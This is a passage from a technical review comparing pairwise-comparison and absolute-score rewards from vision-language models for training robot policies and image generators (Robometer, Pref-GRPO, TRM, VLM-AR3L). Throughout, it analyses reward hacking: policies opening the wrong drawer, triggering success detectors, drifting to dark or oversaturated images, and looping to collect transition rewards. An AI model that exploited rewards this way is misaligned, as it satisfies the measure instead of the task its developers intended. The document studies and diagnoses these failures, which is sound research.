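| Right drawer | 17% | 30% | 54% |

The robot opens the wrong drawer more often in both versions, even though the VLM's preferences are all in the right order in the second. Better discrimination between the drawers limits this increase and, with a weaker penalty, would eventually reverse it. In practice, a pairwise reward depends on how the VLM compares opening the wrong drawer with opening no drawer, and a goal sentence such as "to open the drawer" gives it little reason to call that a tie.

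In attempts by the original policy, Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time. When the failure had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Here too, the overall accuracy was misleading, because most failures had opened nothing and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that can be run before training. A researcher runs the original policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, scores every attempt with the candidate reward, and looks for a type of failure that scores above the attempts it could replace. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their training studies, although they made two of the predictions only after training. Someone has to think of the wrong drawer in advance, which was easy in their scene but may not be in a cluttered kitchen. A team could also run the check on a reward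 model trained on comparisons, because nothing about it is specific to absolute scores.

The repair works only in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, renders the images again, and has Robometer score the new images. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then earned 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. Fine-tuning with these scores made such attempts no more common than fine-tuning with the simulator's measure had.

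*Robometer* (2026) reports the same kind of error in RoboReward during training on a real task. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot handled an object other than the target bowl, and the resulting policy often dropped the corn into various parts of a dish rack instead of the pot.

### The arbitrary zero point

Comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not where zero lies. This has been harmless in most experiments so far, but it causes problems when success ends the episode.

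Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A reward model gives 0.9 per step to an arm that holds the handle of a drawer that is almost open and 1 to a fully open drawer, and the episode ends as soon as the drawer is fully open. With a discount of 0.99, an arm that waits beside the goal for a very long time collects

0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.99² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90

An arm that finishes opening the drawer receives a reward of 1 and nothing more. The best policy for this reward never opens the drawer, even though the reward model ranks every image correctly.

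Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the differences between rewards. But waiting is now worth −0.1 / 0.01 = −10 and finishing is worth 0, so the best policy opens the drawer immediately. Both reward models fit the comparison labels equally well, so a designer can't use the labels to choose between them.

Absolute scores alone don't avoid the trap. If a VLM gave an almost open drawer 0.9 out of 1, waiting would also be worth 90. But a score has a known maximum, so a designer can subtract 1 to make the reward negative in every unfinished state. With comparisons, the reward for a finished drawer is whatever value training happened to produce. RL-VLM-F's tanh guarantees that no reward exceeds 1, so the same subtraction would work there, but the penalty per step would be large if the learned rewards are mostly near −1. Large penalties cause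 the opposite problem in tasks where a mistake also ends the episode. If a walking robot loses 0.1 per step and its episode ends when it falls, it gets a higher total reward by falling immediately than by walking forever. A yes-or-no reward that stays at 0 until success makes waiting worth nothing, provided the VLM doesn't answer yes too early.

*Robometer* uses a penalty of this kind. It adds a base reward of −1 per step to the model's progress estimate and ends the episode when the model's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In two-stage tasks, the base reward is −2 per step during the first stage. If the progress estimate stays between 0 and 1, every first-stage step then earns less than any second-stage step, so the policy gains nothing by staying in the first stage.

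However, ending the episode when the VLM reports success creates another way to exploit the reward, because the quickest way to escape a penalty is to trigger the success detector. Luo and colleagues found that the detector fired on 73% of attempts that opened the correct drawer and on 89% of those that opened the wrong one. Fine-tuning with this method raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11.1 percentage points and the success rate by 5.7.

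Fixed-length episodes remove the incentive to linger. Over Meta-World's 500 steps, with the rewards above, an arm that opens the drawer and keeps it open collects a total reward of about 99, while one that waits beside the goal collects about 89. Luo and colleagues also used a fixed length, 300 steps, for their drawer. In the experiments by Bakshi and Bose, every plan had 20 steps, so a constant error cancelled out when the planner compared them. The published successes of RL-VLM-F on Meta-World therefore provide no evidence about this risk. ALFRED, with its chained instructions, is more exposed to it.

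### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured the gap between learned reward and true success for both comparisons and scores from the same VLM. Wang and colleagues came closest by plotting the rewards learned from each against true progress, but they used an expert's attempt, which doesn't exploit the reward. Luu and colleagues report only success rates, so RL-VLM-F may have failed on ALFRED because the policy exploited the reward or because the policy learned nothing.

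Some parts of a fair test already exist. *Large Reward Models* (2026) provides the kind of model needed, a single VLM adapted to give three kinds of reward from images: an estimate of progress, a judgment of completion and a comparison between moments in time. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It measures the gap between the reward and an oracle's verdict, and the rate at which training produces newly rewarded failures. A robotics team could adapt both measures.

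The experiment would train the same policy four ways, using either comparisons or scores, each either supplied live by the VLM or distilled into a reward model. Every version would use the same VLM, goal sentence and number of images. For live comparisons, the VLM could judge the robot's current view against a fixed set of reference pictures. The scoring versions would need to see those pictures too, since Liu and colleagues found that reference pictures matter a great deal. The robot's arm should be visible, the cabinet should have a second drawer, and some runs should end when the robot succeeds. Half of the distilled runs would stop collecting labels early, to measure what fresh labels add under each format.

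Raw rewards from different versions of the reward model aren't comparable, because a model trained on comparisons has no fixed scale or zero point. Researchers could instead compare the policy's failed attempts with a fixed set of successful ones at regular intervals, and measure how often a failure gets a higher reward than a success. If that share rises while the true success rate stalls, the policy is exploiting the reward. Training would have to continue well past the point of best performance, since exploitation may appear only then, and each version would need far more than the three or five runs that are usual in this field.

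If distillation is what protects a policy, both distilled versions should beat both live ones. If the comparisons themselves help, each pairwise version should have fewer highly rewarded failures than the scored version delivered the same way, distilled or live, including when the arm can block the camera.

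## Does rewarding win rates instead of scores reduce exploitation in image generation?

Pairwise comparisons suit image generators better than robots in several ways. A generator can produce many images for the same prompt, so each image can be compared with others. Each image earns one reward when it is finished, so the policy can't collect more by lingering near a goal, as a robot might. The reward's arbitrary zero point also doesn't matter, because the usual training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the group of images.

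### How GRPO uses a group of images

That algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers first used on language models. A generator such as FLUX.1-dev starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. GRPO adds fresh randomness to the steps, so that one prompt yields different images and each step has a probability that training can raise or lower. Wang, Li and colleagues draw eight images per prompt in 25 steps, all from the same starting noise. A judge gives image i the reward rᵢ, and GRPO turns it into an advantage:

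Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here the advantage measures how well an image did compared with the rest of its group. Training makes the steps that led to the image more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of a step, and it can penalise the generator for moving far from its starting point.

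### Pref-GRPO and its results

In Pref-GRPO, rᵢ is the image's win rate against the other seven. Wang, Li and colleagues designed the method to fix what they call "illusory advantage". They observed that scorers give nearly equal scores to similar images from one prompt, so the standard deviation in the formula is tiny. Dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages, and in their view the policy then optimizes for whatever small bias produced those differences. Win rates range from 0 to 1, which keeps the standard deviation large.

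They trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with win rates from the pairwise judge UnifiedReward-Think, and separately with scores from other models, including HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, and UnifiedReward, a VLM that writes a score. For the main test, UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 600 new prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, and then checked whether the images met them. Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 checks. GenEval is an older test of details such as counts, colours and positions.

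| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores, added | 61.81 | 64.85 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Pairwise win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Rewarding win rates scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than the best score-based reward. The largest gains were in writing requested text inside the image (34.44 to 47.13) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). The tables give one figure per method, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

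The evidence of exploitation is strongest for HPSv2. Its scores kept rising during training while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. The final generator was worse than the original in all ten categories of UniGenBench.

The evidence against training on UnifiedReward scores is mostly sample images, which became unnaturally dark as the score rose. The generator trained on those scores still beat the original on every measure in the paper's main comparisons except one, where the two tied. It reached only 3.14 on UnifiedReward, while the Pref-GRPO generator, which never trained on those scores, reached 3.26. So the score-trained generator was not especially good at earning the reward it was trained on, and exploitation can't be the whole reason it did worse than Pref-GRPO.

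### Do bunched scores explain the difference?

The diagnosis runs into the formula itself. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every advantage unchanged. Take eight images whose scores are 0.001 apart, and eight whose win rates come from a judge that ranks them without contradictions:

| Place | Score | Win rate | Advantage from either |
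|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.007 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2nd | 3.006 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 3rd | 3.005 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 4th | 3.004 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The lower four places have the same values with minus signs. The scores span 0.007 and the win rates span 1, yet GRPO trains on identical numbers in both cases. Wang, Li and colleagues correctly derive that the update contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, but the differences it multiplies shrink in proportion to the standard deviation.

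A drawback of normalisation is that a group of nearly identical images counts as much as a group with one clear success, and win rates have the same problem. If eight images are equally good and the judge guesses, their win rates still differ by chance, and GRPO scales those differences up to a full-sized update.

The direct remedy is to drop the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, training without the division raises the success rate, while training with it raises an arcsine function of that rate. The function is steepest where nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, so those groups get extra weight. Without the division, the top image in the example would have an advantage of 0.0035 from its score and 0.5 from its win rate. Bunched scores would then barely move the generator,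 and win rates would bring back the amplification that Pref-GRPO was meant to remove.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that shrinking the advantages would only slow the drift towards the scorer's biases. They report no score baseline that leaves the advantages undivided or divides them by the spread across all prompts.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether bunching matters in *Think Before You Score*. They trained an image-editing generator twice with the same settings, once with scores from their own judge, TRM, and once with scores from a larger judge, EditScore. By step 300, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and by 50.5% with EditScore. The two generators scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing test, and the one trained with EditScore was slightly ahead on another. The wider spread with TRM, which Bai and colleagues present as an advantage,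 made little difference to the result.

### Better ordering or a better judge?

If spread doesn't matter, the gain must come from the order of the images, the relative spacing of their rewards, or a better judge. The main comparison can't separate these, because the scores came from UnifiedReward and the choices from UnifiedReward-Think, which also reasons before it answers.

In one ablation, Wang, Li and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner, then trained on those win rates. This kept the same judge and changed only the form of the reward.

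| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| UnifiedReward-Think's choices | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Converting scores to win rates accounted for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench (about 12%) and 26% of the gain on GenEval. The rest came with the new judge. Wang, Li and colleagues still call the relative objective "the key stabilizing factor", because the converted win rates substantially reduced the drift toward darker images in their samples.

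Both findings can be right. Converting scores to win rates keeps the order of the images and changes only the spacing between them, which matters when one image scores far from the others. Suppose seven images score 3.00 to 3.06 in steps of 0.01, and the darkest scores 3.50 because the scorer is biased towards dark images. With scores, the darkest image gets an advantage of 2.63 and even the second-best gets −0.18, so training pushes the generator away from every image except the darkest. With win rates, the darkest image gets 1.53 and the second-best gets 1.09, so training still favours the darkest image, but less strongly.

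The same flattening discards useful information if the outlier is the only image that follows the prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) makes this argument about training generators on isolated pairs of a winner and a loser. Such pairs don't record how much better the winner is, which a reliable scorer would measure, and one unlucky comparison can push down a fairly good image. Bad luck affects win rates less because each image is compared seven times, but win rates also lose the size of the differences between images.

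#### What a tie hides

UnifiedReward's scores have another weakness that conversion can't fix. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of generated images in which only one image had a visible structural flaw, such as a distorted object. They counted how often each scorer gave the image without the flaw the higher score.

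| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

When UnifiedReward's scores differed, they were right in 86 of 110 pairs, or 78%. But it gave equal scores to almost half of the pairs, and converting equal scores to a win rate doesn't show which image is better. A judge that looks at both images may be able to break those ties correctly, which would explain why the conversion helped so little and the pairwise judge helped so much.

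Less exploitation under win rates would not show that the pairwise format caused the improvement, since a better scorer might break the ties too. UnifiedReward can judge pairs as well as single images, so the experiment could have included a run that used its pairwise choices, changing the format but keeping the judge. Hong and colleagues did not test a pairwise judge on their flawed images either.

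### A taste for darkness wins comparisons too

Suppose eight images follow the prompt equally well and the judge picks the darker one of any pair 80% of the time. The darkest image wins 80% of its comparisons on average and the brightest 20%. After normalisation, the darkest image has an average advantage of about 1.2, compared with 1.53 if the judge always chose the darker one. Once training has made the whole group darker, the darkest of the new eight still has the highest average win rate. The drift stops only if the judge starts picking the lighter image, or if the penalty for moving away from the original generator outweighs the reward.

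Win rates can also magnify a scorer's slight bias. If a scorer adds a thousandth of a point for darkness, the bonus hardly matters in a group whose images vary widely in other qualities. But if the images are otherwise equal, converting the scores to win rates gives the darkest image a perfect win rate. Normalising the scores also magnifies the bias, as the table of eight images showed, so neither reward prevents this.

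Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether Pref-GRPO could cope with mistakes by flipping each comparison at random with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random flips are an easier case than biased mistakes because they pull every expected win rate towards one half in the same proportion, and dividing by the standard deviation largely undoes that. The experiment did not test mistakes that favour dark pictures.

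In the sample images, Pref-GRPO keeps the original look of FLUX.1-dev. This suggests that UnifiedReward-Think doesn't strongly reward dark or saturated pictures, at least in the training that Wang, Li and colleagues ran. Other pairwise judges may still have such biases. When Tripathi and colleagues tested language models as judges of text, irrelevant edits changed far more verdicts in comparisons than in scores. The evidence on colour in Pref-GRPO consists of pictures that Wang, Li and colleagues chose, although average brightness and saturation are easy to compute.

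The automatic quality scores in the paper are also poor at detecting some failures. Aesthetic Score, one of the paper's independent measures, rated the flawed image higher in 118 of the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues collected.

#### The same failures in another generator

Hong and colleagues found similar exploitation in Janus-Pro, a generator with a different design. Training on HPS scores produced vivid, oversaturated images. Training on an object detector's score, or on a VLM's score for how well the image matched the prompt, produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Adding the HPS and detector scores helped only partly, as adding HPSv2 and CLIP had for FLUX.1-dev. Under every reward they tried, the generator produced bent rackets, extra limbs or merged bodies.

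Their fix kept absolute scores. They took a general-purpose VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and automatically refined its prompt on about 200 images until it could tell sound images from flawed ones. The extra reward, ArtifactReward, is the VLM's probability of answering "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. It gave the sound image the higher score in 161 of the 202 pairs.

Adding it to the HPS reward raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 on WISE, a test whose prompts require world knowledge. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, as one would expect if some of the earlier gain had come from lurid colour. A single-image score therefore reduced exploitation when it measured something the other rewards had missed.

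### A reward that cannot rise

Exploitation usually shows up as a reward that rises while quality falls, but the average win rate can't rise. In a group of eight images, each of the 28 pairs has one winner, so the eight win rates always average 0.5, whether the images are improving, turning dark or becoming distorted.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that for any reward that depends on the rest of the group, subtracting the group's mean makes GRPO favor outputs that beat the others over outputs that help the group as a whole. This does real damage with rewards such as diversity. With two outputs per prompt, a bonus for being different has no effect on GRPO.

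Win rates are a special case because the designer wants each image to beat the others. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives a win rate a weight of K/(K − 1) in a group of K images, or 8/7 for eight images. This makes the step slightly larger without changing its direction. Gao and colleagues propose a correction that credits each output for its effect on the group's total. It would give win rates no weight, because their total never changes.

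They also prove that an update based on wins and losses may not improve any fixed objective. This can happen when preferences are circular. Suppose the judge prefers style A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the generator currently makes 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. If images of the same style split their wins evenly, then against a random image from the generator, A wins 60% of the time, B wins 25% and C wins 65%. Training therefore favours C. When C becomes common, B starts to win, and then A again. The generator can keep changing without improving, while the average win rate stays at 50%.

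Gao and colleagues experimented on language models and did not train on win rates, so it is unknown how much circling occurs with real image judges. Their result still means that a team using win rates needs an outside measure, such as comparisons with a fixed set of reference images, to tell progress from drift.

### The case for scoring one image at a time

Bai and colleagues chose single-image scores for training generators and give two reasons. One is that pairwise judges contradict themselves when the images swap places. They showed three general-purpose VLMs pairs of edited images in both orders:

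| Judge | Average accuracy | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice slightly more than half the time when the order was reversed, although its accuracy was almost the same in both orders. None of the three models had been trained specifically as a judge, and the test did not include UnifiedReward-Think, which had.

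Position bias does less harm than it could within a GRPO group because an image's position is unrelated to its content. The bias makes the ranking less accurate, but it doesn't push the generator toward any particular kind of image.

The other reason is cost. Scoring a group of G images takes G requests, and comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2. Wang, Li and colleagues timed both on the same hardware, with four groups in each training step:

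| Images per group | Requests for scores | Time | Requests for comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

Time grew more slowly than the number of requests because the server handles many at once, and Wang, Li and colleagues consider the four extra seconds at eight images modest. These counts assume one request per pair, so comparing each pair in both orders would double them. Bai and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with groups of 24 images, and comparing every pair would take 276 comparisons per group instead of 24 scores. Comparing each image with only a few others would take less computation, but an image's reward would then depend more on which images it was compared with.

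Scoring images one at a time can produce many ties. Bai and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, before any training as a judge, gave equal scores to 40.9% of the pairs in one test and 56.6% in another. TRM, which they built from the same model and trained partly on preferences, reduced this to 12.2% and 20.7%. TRM writes a checklist for each prompt, typically 8 to 14 points, marks each point as met or not, and then gives the image a score between 0 and 10.

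Training on TRM's scores raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73, a gain of 7 points, compared with 7.6 for Pref-GRPO. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams started from slightly different baselines and used different group sizes and settings. Still, they suggest that a careful scorer can improve this generator about as much as a pairwise judge can. Bai and colleagues did not train on a win-rate reward, and nobody else appears to have published a head-to-head test or an independent replication of Pref-GRPO.

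### Ranking the whole group at once

A judge that accepts many images could rank the group in one request, which would remove most of the cost. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) includes a formula for turning such a ranking into rewards. For an output in position p, counting the best as 0, in a group of G:

r = 1 − 2p / (G − 1)

The best image gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets −1. In a strict ranking of G images, an image with p others ranked above it has a win rate of 1 − p/(G − 1). The reward is twice this win rate minus one, so GRPO computes exactly the same advantages from both. One ranking of eight images can replace 28 pairwise comparisons, provided the judge puts the images in the same order either way.

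Two other works report benefits from judging a group together, though all three concern written answers rather than images. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) argues that scoring answers in isolation can put them in the wrong order, and trains a ranking model that reads all the candidates at once. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge ranks the answers that have already passed a check for correctness. Across repeated judgments, the rewards varied less than when the judge scored each answer alone, with an average variance of 0.016 against 0.026. Lower variance shows that the judge is more consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistake, and the two variances are comparable only if both rewards cover a similar range.

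Longer prompts with images may bring back order effects in a worse form. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o was weaker on images in the middle of a long sequence, and most images in a group of eight are in the middle.

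## Can comparisons and scores be combined?

Comparisons leave the reward's zero point undetermined, and single scores often fail to separate a good attempt from a mediocre one. Three methods from 2026 combine signals to try to avoid these weaknesses. Robometer trains on progress estimates and comparisons together. TRM, the judge that Bai and colleagues built for image generators, trains on scored examples and then on pairs. VLM-AR3L, from Chen and colleagues, uses only comparisons but learns two kinds of reward from them.

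### Progress within a video, preferences between videos

Robometer is a VLM with about four billion parameters that estimates progress at every frame of a robot video. Each training example contains an instruction and two videos, each eight frames long so that the model can't use duration as a clue to quality. Training minimises the sum of three losses.

The progress loss mainly uses recordings of successful attempts. Frame t of a recording with T frames gets the target t/T, so the target rises in equal steps to 1. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and shares each target between the two nearest ones. If qₜ(b) is the share in bin b and pₜ(b) is the probability the model gives that bin,

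progress loss = −(1/T) × sum over frames t and bins b of qₜ(b) × log pₜ(b)

The progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the model's probabilities. Unlike comparisons, progress targets give the reward a scale, with 0 at the start of the task and 1 at the end. But they are crude. If the arm spends the first half of a recording reaching for the handle, the target reaches 0.5 while the drawer is still shut. Targets are even harder to set for failed attempts, because the arm may open the drawer halfway and let it slide shut, and nobody has labelled each frame.

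The preference loss can use those failures. The model reads both videos and outputs one number z, from which it computes the probability that the first video is better, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Then

preference loss = −log σ(z) if the first video is better, and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second is

The right answer usually follows from how the program built the pair. It may pair a successful attempt with a failed one, a robot following the instruction with one doing a different task, or a normal video with one in which part of the action runs backwards. More than 170,000 of the roughly one million training recordings are used only for comparisons, because their end points or success labels are too unreliable for progress targets.

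The third loss trains an estimate of whether the task is finished.

#### What the comparisons add

*Robometer* trained versions of its model with and without the comparisons and tested them on videos from scenes outside the training set. The first column below shows how steadily predicted progress rises during successful videos. The second shows how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. The third is the average final reward of successes minus that of failures.

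| Training | Rise during successes | Ranking of attempts | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes. A model that only counted frames would score a perfect 1 there, but it would give failed and successful attempts the same final reward. The progress-only model comes close to doing this. Training on comparisons between videos teaches the model to tell failures from successes, even when the training set contains no real failures.

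The form of the preference loss also matters. *Robometer* reports a version trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately and then compares the scores. That version's ranking figure was 0.33, about the same as with no comparisons. The researchers think the two-video version does better because the network can use information from both videos at once.

However, the policy never receives the preference output. During policy training, Robometer takes one video and returns a progress estimate, so the comparisons can affect the reward only through the network weights that the two outputs share. The losses don't force the outputs to agree, so the model could rank video A above video B and still estimate more progress in B.

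Robometer's preferences are much more accurate than those of a prompted general-purpose VLM. Given the final frames of two attempts and RL-VLM-F's questions, GPT-5 mini picked the better attempt in 55.5% of pairs. Robometer, which compares the whole videos, picked it in 82.5%. These pairs were harder for a general-purpose VLM than the drawer images on which Gemini-2.0-Flash reached 84%, because the videos showed real scenes with the robot in view and many attempts differed only in quality.

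#### Policies trained on the combination

The researchers trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five runs per reward. Policies rewarded by the full model learned faster than those rewarded by either reduced version, and needed a quarter to half as many steps as policies that received only a success signal. This is the most direct evidence that adding comparisons to a scorer improves the policy as well as the scorer.

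They also improved an existing policy on a real robot arm. The policy started with a 20% success rate on both tasks.

| Reward | Put a bowl on the table | Put corn in a pot, then add the lid |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials. On the bowl task, RoboReward reported six true successes and 45 false ones, while Robometer reported 18 true successes and no false ones.

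The comparisons don't account for all of Robometer's advantage over RoboReward. Robometer was trained on about 20 times as many recordings and gives a reward at every frame, whereas RoboReward is designed to score an attempt once. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer had a ranking figure of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. With the larger dataset, it reached 0.64.

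A smaller experiment used Robometer's progress scores and its pairwise comparisons for the same task. The researchers had 615 short clips of a two-armed robot doing various things and wanted the 100 most relevant to a given instruction. They ranked the clips once by progress score and once by comparing every pair. Both rankings found mostly relevant clips, but comparing every pair takes 188,805 comparisons instead of 615 scores.

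### Pairs in training, single scores in use

Bai and colleagues wanted a judge that scores images one at a time, for cost and consistency, but still notices small differences between similar images. They trained their judge, TRM, first on about 48,000 scored examples and then on about 4,000 pairs in which one image was known to be better.

For each pair, TRM writes eight separate evaluations of each image without seeing the other image. Reinforcement learning then rewards the evaluations whose scores put the pair in the right order. (This trains the judge. The generator's own training comes later, with the finished judge supplying its reward.)

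Their first version rewarded TRM with a Bradley-Terry probability:

σ((score of the better image − score of the worse image − m) / τ)

Here m is a required margin and τ controls how sharply the reward rises. The reward keeps growing with the gap, even after the order is right, so TRM learned to push good images towards the top of its scale and bad ones towards the bottom. Two decent images would both end up near 10, and an image generator would learn nothing from the difference between them. A labeller who is always right causes the same problem in RL-VLM-F, where only the tanh limits the gap.

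In the final version, called PD-GRPO, an evaluation earns 1 if its score is on the right side of the other image's average score by more than m, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, the worse image always gets 0.60, m is 0.05 and τ is 0.1:

| Score for the better image | Bradley-Terry reward | PD-GRPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

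A score of 0.95 now earns no more reward than a score of 0.66, so training does not push TRM to exaggerate. Once all 16 evaluations of a pair pass, they receive equal rewards and the pair stops changing the model.

Like the Bradley-Terry loss, PD-GRPO does not fix the zero point, so the earlier training on scored examples has to set it, as the progress loss does in Robometer. A penalty for moving far from the earlier model helps keep the zero point from shifting.

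Most of TRM's accuracy as a judge also comes from the scored examples. The table shows how often the model ordered pairs of images correctly on four benchmarks, two for generated images and two for edited ones.

| Benchmark | Before training | After scored examples | After pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench (generation) | 58.9% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| MMRB2 (generation) | 59.4% | 65.8% | 67.9% |
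| MMRB2 (editing) | 30.9% | 53.0% | 58.2% |
| EditReward (editing) | 33.8% | 67.8% | 71.3% |

The pairs account for between 9% and 25% of the total improvement. This share is weak evidence of how much one pair is worth compared with one score, because the pairs came second, after the easier gains had been made, and there were only a twelfth as many pairs as scores.

Generators trained with TRM improved. On a test of long, detailed prompts, the generator BAGEL's score rose from 75.6 to 81.4, compared with 78.1 when it was trained with an earlier method, AlphaGRPO. These experiments used TRM only after both stages of its training, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed to the gains.

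### Two rewards from the same comparisons

The name VLM-AR3L refers to "absolute and relative rewards", which is misleading here because the method learns both rewards from the same pairwise preferences, and the VLM never scores individual images. Chen and colleagues call their state reward "absolute" because it gives one number to one image, but they train it with the Bradley-Terry model, as RL-VLM-F does. Their "relative" reward is a transition reward.

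The transition reward comes from a second network, F, which takes two images and outputs the probability that the first is better. At step t, the program compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, once in each order:

p⁺ = F(current, earlier) and p⁻ = F(earlier, current)

The transition reward is then

- +1 if p⁺ > 0.52 and p⁻ < 0.48
- −1 if p⁻ > 0.52 and p⁺ < 0.48
- 0 otherwise

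The two-way check is useful because F's design doesn't guarantee opposite answers when the two images are swapped. In training, Chen and colleagues also relabel ties as if the second image were no improvement, which probably pulls F towards the first image when two images look alike. Both p⁺ and p⁻ would then be above 0.5, and the check would return 0.

The policy receives the average of the state reward and the transition reward.

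#### A task with no best state

Chen and colleagues built RingWorld, a small environment in which an agent must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Each position should be preferred to the one before it, so the preferences form a circle, like those for the three pictures of the cloth. Under any state reward based on position, the best policy would be to go to the position with the highest reward and stay there. The agent learned the task with the transition reward but not with the state reward.

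The failure occurs because a single image doesn't show which way the agent is moving. If it did, a state reward could favour clockwise motion.

#### Minecraft

RL-VLM-F had already reached 100% on the six control and robot tasks, so the transition reward had no room to help there. The differences appeared in Minecraft, where the agent sees only a first-person view:

| Task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
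|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

VLM-AR3L did better than RL-VLM-F on all four tasks, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from only three runs. RL-VLM-F's results varied by 22 to 38 points between runs, about as much as most of the gaps between the two methods. The description of the tests also seems incomplete, since three runs with five attempts each can give 93% or 100% but not 95%.

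In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested F against live queries to a VLM, Phi-3.5, which compared the current and earlier images at every step. They trained F on Phi-3.5's stored answers. Policies trained with F consistently did better and needed about a twentieth as many VLM queries. Both versions compared pairs and used the same VLM, so distilling Phi-3.5's answers into F seems to have helped, probably by averaging out some of its many mistakes.

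### A reward for going round in circles

A transition reward that suits RingWorld could cause problems on other tasks. The argument below is deduced from the formula, not from experimental results.

Suppose F passes the 0.52 threshold only if the drawer has moved at least 1 mm between the two images. The arm pulls the drawer out by 16 mm in 16 steps, then lets it slide back by 0.05 mm per step. While sliding back, the drawer moves only 0.8 mm in 16 steps, so the transition reward never falls to −1. A full cycle takes 336 steps, of which 29 earn +1 and the rest earn 0. The drawer ends where it began, so the arm can repeat the cycle.

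The state reward discourages this, because the drawer is less open for most of the cycle. With equal weights and no discounting, the cycle earns more total reward than holding the drawer still if the state reward changes by less than about 0.17 over those 16 mm.

The formula also rewards time spent making progress, regardless of the distance covered. An arm that opens the drawer by 0.1 mm per step for 500 steps opens it by 5 cm and collects about 490 in transition rewards. An arm that opens it by 20 cm in the first 100 steps and then holds it there collects about 115.

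Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a condition that rules out such cycles. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where F now stands for the extra reward, γ is the discount factor and Φ, called the potential, gives one number to each state. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted rewards add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because everything in between cancels. If γ is 1, any path that returns to its starting state earns exactly 0. A slow retreat then costs as much as a fast advance earned.

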